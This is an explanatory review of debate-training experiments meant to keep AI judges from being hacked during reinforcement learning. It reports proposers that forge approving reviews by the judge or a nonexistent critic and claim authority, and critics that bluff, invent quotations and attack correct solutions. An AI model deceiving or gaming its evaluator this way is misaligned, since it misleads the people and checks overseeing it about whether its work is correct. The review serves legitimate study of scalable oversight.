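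The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

They compared three kinds of training:

- With the judge alone, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct.
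- With debate, a critic read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided.
- With true labels, a program compared the answer with the answer key, and there was no judge.

In the first two conditions, the answer key served only to measure results. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six of the eight favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both.

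With the judge alone, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's approval kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. With true labels, it peaked at 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true labels.

The two extra points matter less than the absence of a later drop in accuracy. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, because they see only the judge's approval, which is highest when the system has been fooling the judge for longest.

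Kenton and colleagues also tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It fell steadily when the judge worked alone, but took much longer to fall with debate.

The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is too confident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison is also based on only three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with true labels.

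The debate runs used a quarter of the judge-only runs' learning rate, to keep the two roles stable, and spent only half of each batch on writing solutions. Slower learning would delay judge hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. The three judge-only runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how much of the debate runs' stability came from slower learning.

Judge hacking may be hard to notice partly because it carries over to new problems. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. Models trained on true labels did much better on the problems they had practised than on new ones, but the gap was smaller for models trained on the judge's approval. The paper suggests that the judge may have much the same weakness on every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. A developer who tested the system on new problems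 would therefore still see the judge's approval rise, and might mistake that for real progress.

### Declaring victory over an absent critic

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add favourable reviews to its own solutions, written as if by the judge or by a critic who had found nothing wrong. About 90% of solutions contained such reviews when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposer also wrote in an authoritative tone, took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed.

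One sample solution is to a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Nine numbered letters arrive in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, and got 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done, and counting those cases gives 704. The proposer still wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob was the name for the critic and this condition had no critic, and the judge accepted the answer.

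The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. When the proposer faced this judge without a critic, it wrote statements such as "The judge is convinced".

The claim on the town forum that the appendix answers both points was at least a reply to real objections, whereas in these solutions the proposer made up both the scrutiny and its result. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but they were evidently not enough. As training went on, the standard judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so the judge seems to have relied more on the proposer's account of how well the solution had withstood scrutiny.

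Late in training with debate, the proposer no longer behaved this way with the standard judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Inventing a critic is probably pointless when the judge is about to read what a real one says. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents, or why.

### Critics that bluff

The critic is also trained to win over the judge, and it gets more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, including a correct one. The standard instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm solutions that were right. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Instructions that instead asked for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour.

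When the researchers told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, it obeyed at first. It then learned to ignore the instruction, evidently because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and reached roughly the same peak accuracy as before.

What the critic learned depended on the judge. The table shows how the debaters behaved late in training.

| Judge | Who speaks | Proposer | Critic |
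|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Proposer only | Writes as the judge or a critic, claims authority | None |
| Standard | Proposer, then critic | Takes shortcuts, sometimes calls a problem flawed | Points out skipped steps, quibbles over wording |
| Weakened | Proposer only | Writes as the judge, declares it convinced | None |
| Weakened | Proposer, then critic | Much as with the standard judge | Invents quotations, falsely says the proposer misread the problem |
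| Weakened | Proposer, critic, then rebuttal | Uses capitals and accuses the critic in its rebuttal | Bluffs as in the row above |

Some of the criticism presented to the standard judge was good. In one debate, the proposer minimised an expression using a value that the numbers in the problem could never reach. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge checked the point and rejected the solution. In another, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. The weakened judge could not check arguments this way, and the critic's bluffs easily swayed it.

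The researchers also had to limit how much the critic could write. In early experiments without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the proposer writes, the proposer gets the same reward for right and wrong answers.

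Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, kept the contest balanced. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though accuracy stayed stable. The paper concludes that, with current models and formats, debate training probably leads debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

A word limit also reduces *r*, the chance that the judge recognises a flaw, for the errors that are hardest to explain. An arithmetic slip can be explained in 50 words, but a subtle error in a long proof may need more, and the critic will then lose even though it has found the flaw. The limit corrects only for the judge's preference for length, and a different judge may have other weaknesses that a word limit can't fix.

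Kenton and colleagues also tested finding flaws separately from getting the judge to accept them. They trained only the critic, using the answer key and a fixed set of solutions. The critic learned fairly well when rewarded for deciding correctly whether each solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could raise *d*, its chance of finding a flaw, much more easily than *r*, its chance of getting the judge to accept one. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for the critic to learn from.

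### Better answers from a misled judge

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, provided that the proposer's answers become more accurate, because after training a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic and all later turns. They compare the critic to a lawyer whose duty is to argue one side. But they admit that the real critic fell short of this ideal, since it used capital letters and called flaws catastrophic and irrefutable.

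Another group trained debaters on easier mathematics problems in 2026, and Kenton and colleagues discuss that work alongside their own. The proposer's accuracy also rose, even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with harsh, baseless criticism and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the proposer could no longer answer.

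A proposer can learn from a judge who is often wrong, as long as correct solutions are more likely to win than wrong ones. Suppose that 90% of solutions are correct, and a misled judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right only about 28% of the time. But a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training pushes the proposer towards correct solutions.

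The verdicts would be of little help in deciding whether a particular solution was right. In this example, a solution the judge rejected would still be correct 88% of the time. Good results from debate training therefore don't show that users should trust the verdict of a debate between the trained systems. Developers need to measure the accuracy of the answers and the reliability of the verdicts separately.

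Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two projects partly to their harder problems and more capable models. The other group limited how long its debaters could reason, and Kenton and colleagues think this was to compensate for using problems the model could already mostly solve. The tight limits Kenton and colleagues put on critiques may matter just as much, since their critic also dominated when it could write at length.

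### Choosing the best of many answers

Training debaters is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to see where training would lead. In its 2026 experiments, an AI model wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in one version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers then picked the solutions that scored best, which imitates the direction in which training would push the model but leaves the model unchanged.

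The researchers tried this on 28 problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater. When they picked programs using the judge's score alone, the chosen programs were more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this. A critic also helped with formal proofs in Lean. On visual logic puzzles, picking by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

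Picking the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no detectable difference overall. A follow-up analysis, posted in the discussion of the results, suggests most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques. This is a difficulty for the 2018 proposal, which relies on the critic improving along with the proposer.

Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In their early experiments, debate with a critic that did not learn did no better than training with the judge alone. The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Over many rounds of training, a proposer can learn what a fixed critic always misses and exploit it on every problem. Picking from 50 solutions to one problem can find one whose flaws the critic misses, but it can't teach the proposer a trick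 that works on other problems. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't study tricks that carry over between questions, and that its sample may be too small to detect modest gains from a stronger critic.

The experiments also include a critique that worked for the wrong reason. A program was supposed to calculate how many random steps, on average, it takes to visit every point of a small network. The most successful critique tested it on three points in a row, starting from the middle. It said that the correct answer was 4 while the program gave 6, and the judge became certain that the program was wrong. The program was wrong, but the correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average.

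The judge in this setup had to reply with a single word and could not work out the sum. It accepted a specific number, which happened to support a true conclusion. A critic trained on this verdict would learn to offer exact figures, whether or not they were right.

### Training a critic to give probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, in which the critic assigns a probability to each part of an argument, has also had a first test in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. The prover (the proposer) debated the estimator (the critic), defending the claim that a certain answer was correct. More capable AI models decided whether the smaller claim at the end of each debate was true.

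Neither side clearly learned its role. The smallest model's estimator was right about 60% of the time, with no upward trend during training, and its prover barely changed from its untrained behaviour. The larger models did not clearly do better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%.

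Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models settled on strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information. The measurements support the lack of information much more strongly than the exploitation, because the prover hardly changed and so had not learned to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way training works, not just the use of small models. But they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts on the final claims as limitations, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

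The experiment shows that a guarantee about ideal players gives no assurance that training will produce such players. Guan and Hou say that the result does not refute the theory, which assumes that both sides already play well. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem that the protocol was designed to solve. They recommend training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are reliable, and only then letting the two sides compete.

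### Why the experiments disagree about rebuttals

The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether it helps to let the proposer answer the critic. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates between untrained models, almost no verdicts changed. In the experiments of Arnesen and colleagues, the judge was as accurate after one turn each, when neither side could reply to the other, as after two. Hearing both sides helped the judge, but hearing them answer each other added little, since accuracy was 75% when each side's speeches were written without seeing the other's and 77% in real debate.

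Kenton and colleagues found that critiques and rebuttals clearly helped in training with the weakened judge. The judge was most reliable when the proposer could reply to a critique, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training with a rebuttal under the weakened judge produced a proposer almost as accurate as debate training under the standard judge. This comparison is less open to the worry about learning rates, because both kinds of debate involved two roles. With the standard judge, early experiments showed no advantage from adding a rebuttal.

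In one debate with the weakened judge, the critic told the judge to look carefully at a particular calculation, without pointing to any error. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, which was true, and the judge accepted the solution. But a judge who can't do the calculation might still take such a critique as a warning.

The judge's ability probably explains much of this, because a judge who can test an objection has less need for a reply to it. The contrast between the standard and weakened judges in Kenton's experiments supports this most directly, although the result for the standard judge was preliminary. In the debates that Elasky and colleagues found useful, the judge nearly always did some checking of its own.

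This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals improved the choice of programs even when the judge could reason at length before deciding.

The critics also had different incentives. Elasky's critics had no reason to attack a correct solution, whereas Kenton's critic gained whenever a correct solution lost, and Arcadia's critic was told not to concede. Kenton's and Arcadia's critics made many bad objections, and replies are most useful against those. If critics wrongly attack 2% of correct solutions, even perfect replies can save only that 2%, but if they attack every correct solution, replies may decide most of the verdicts.

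Training can also turn a small effect into a large one. A rebuttal that changes three verdicts in a hundred barely affects a test score. But if all three involve the same misleading style, the rebuttal may keep training from rewarding that style, and the proposer may never adopt it. Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on debates that had already taken place, so they could not have detected this effect.

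A rebuttal can also do harm. Arcadia found that rebuttals on the Lean proofs made the chosen solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. A rebuttal gives the proposer a second chance to persuade, and the judge in that experiment had to assess the proofs without running them. Kenton's weakened judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, even though the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. The benefit may have come from the few true statements they contained.

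To separate these explanations, someone would have to train critics under each incentive and have judges of different strengths read their debates with and without the rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues came closest, by changing the judge while keeping the critic's incentive the same.
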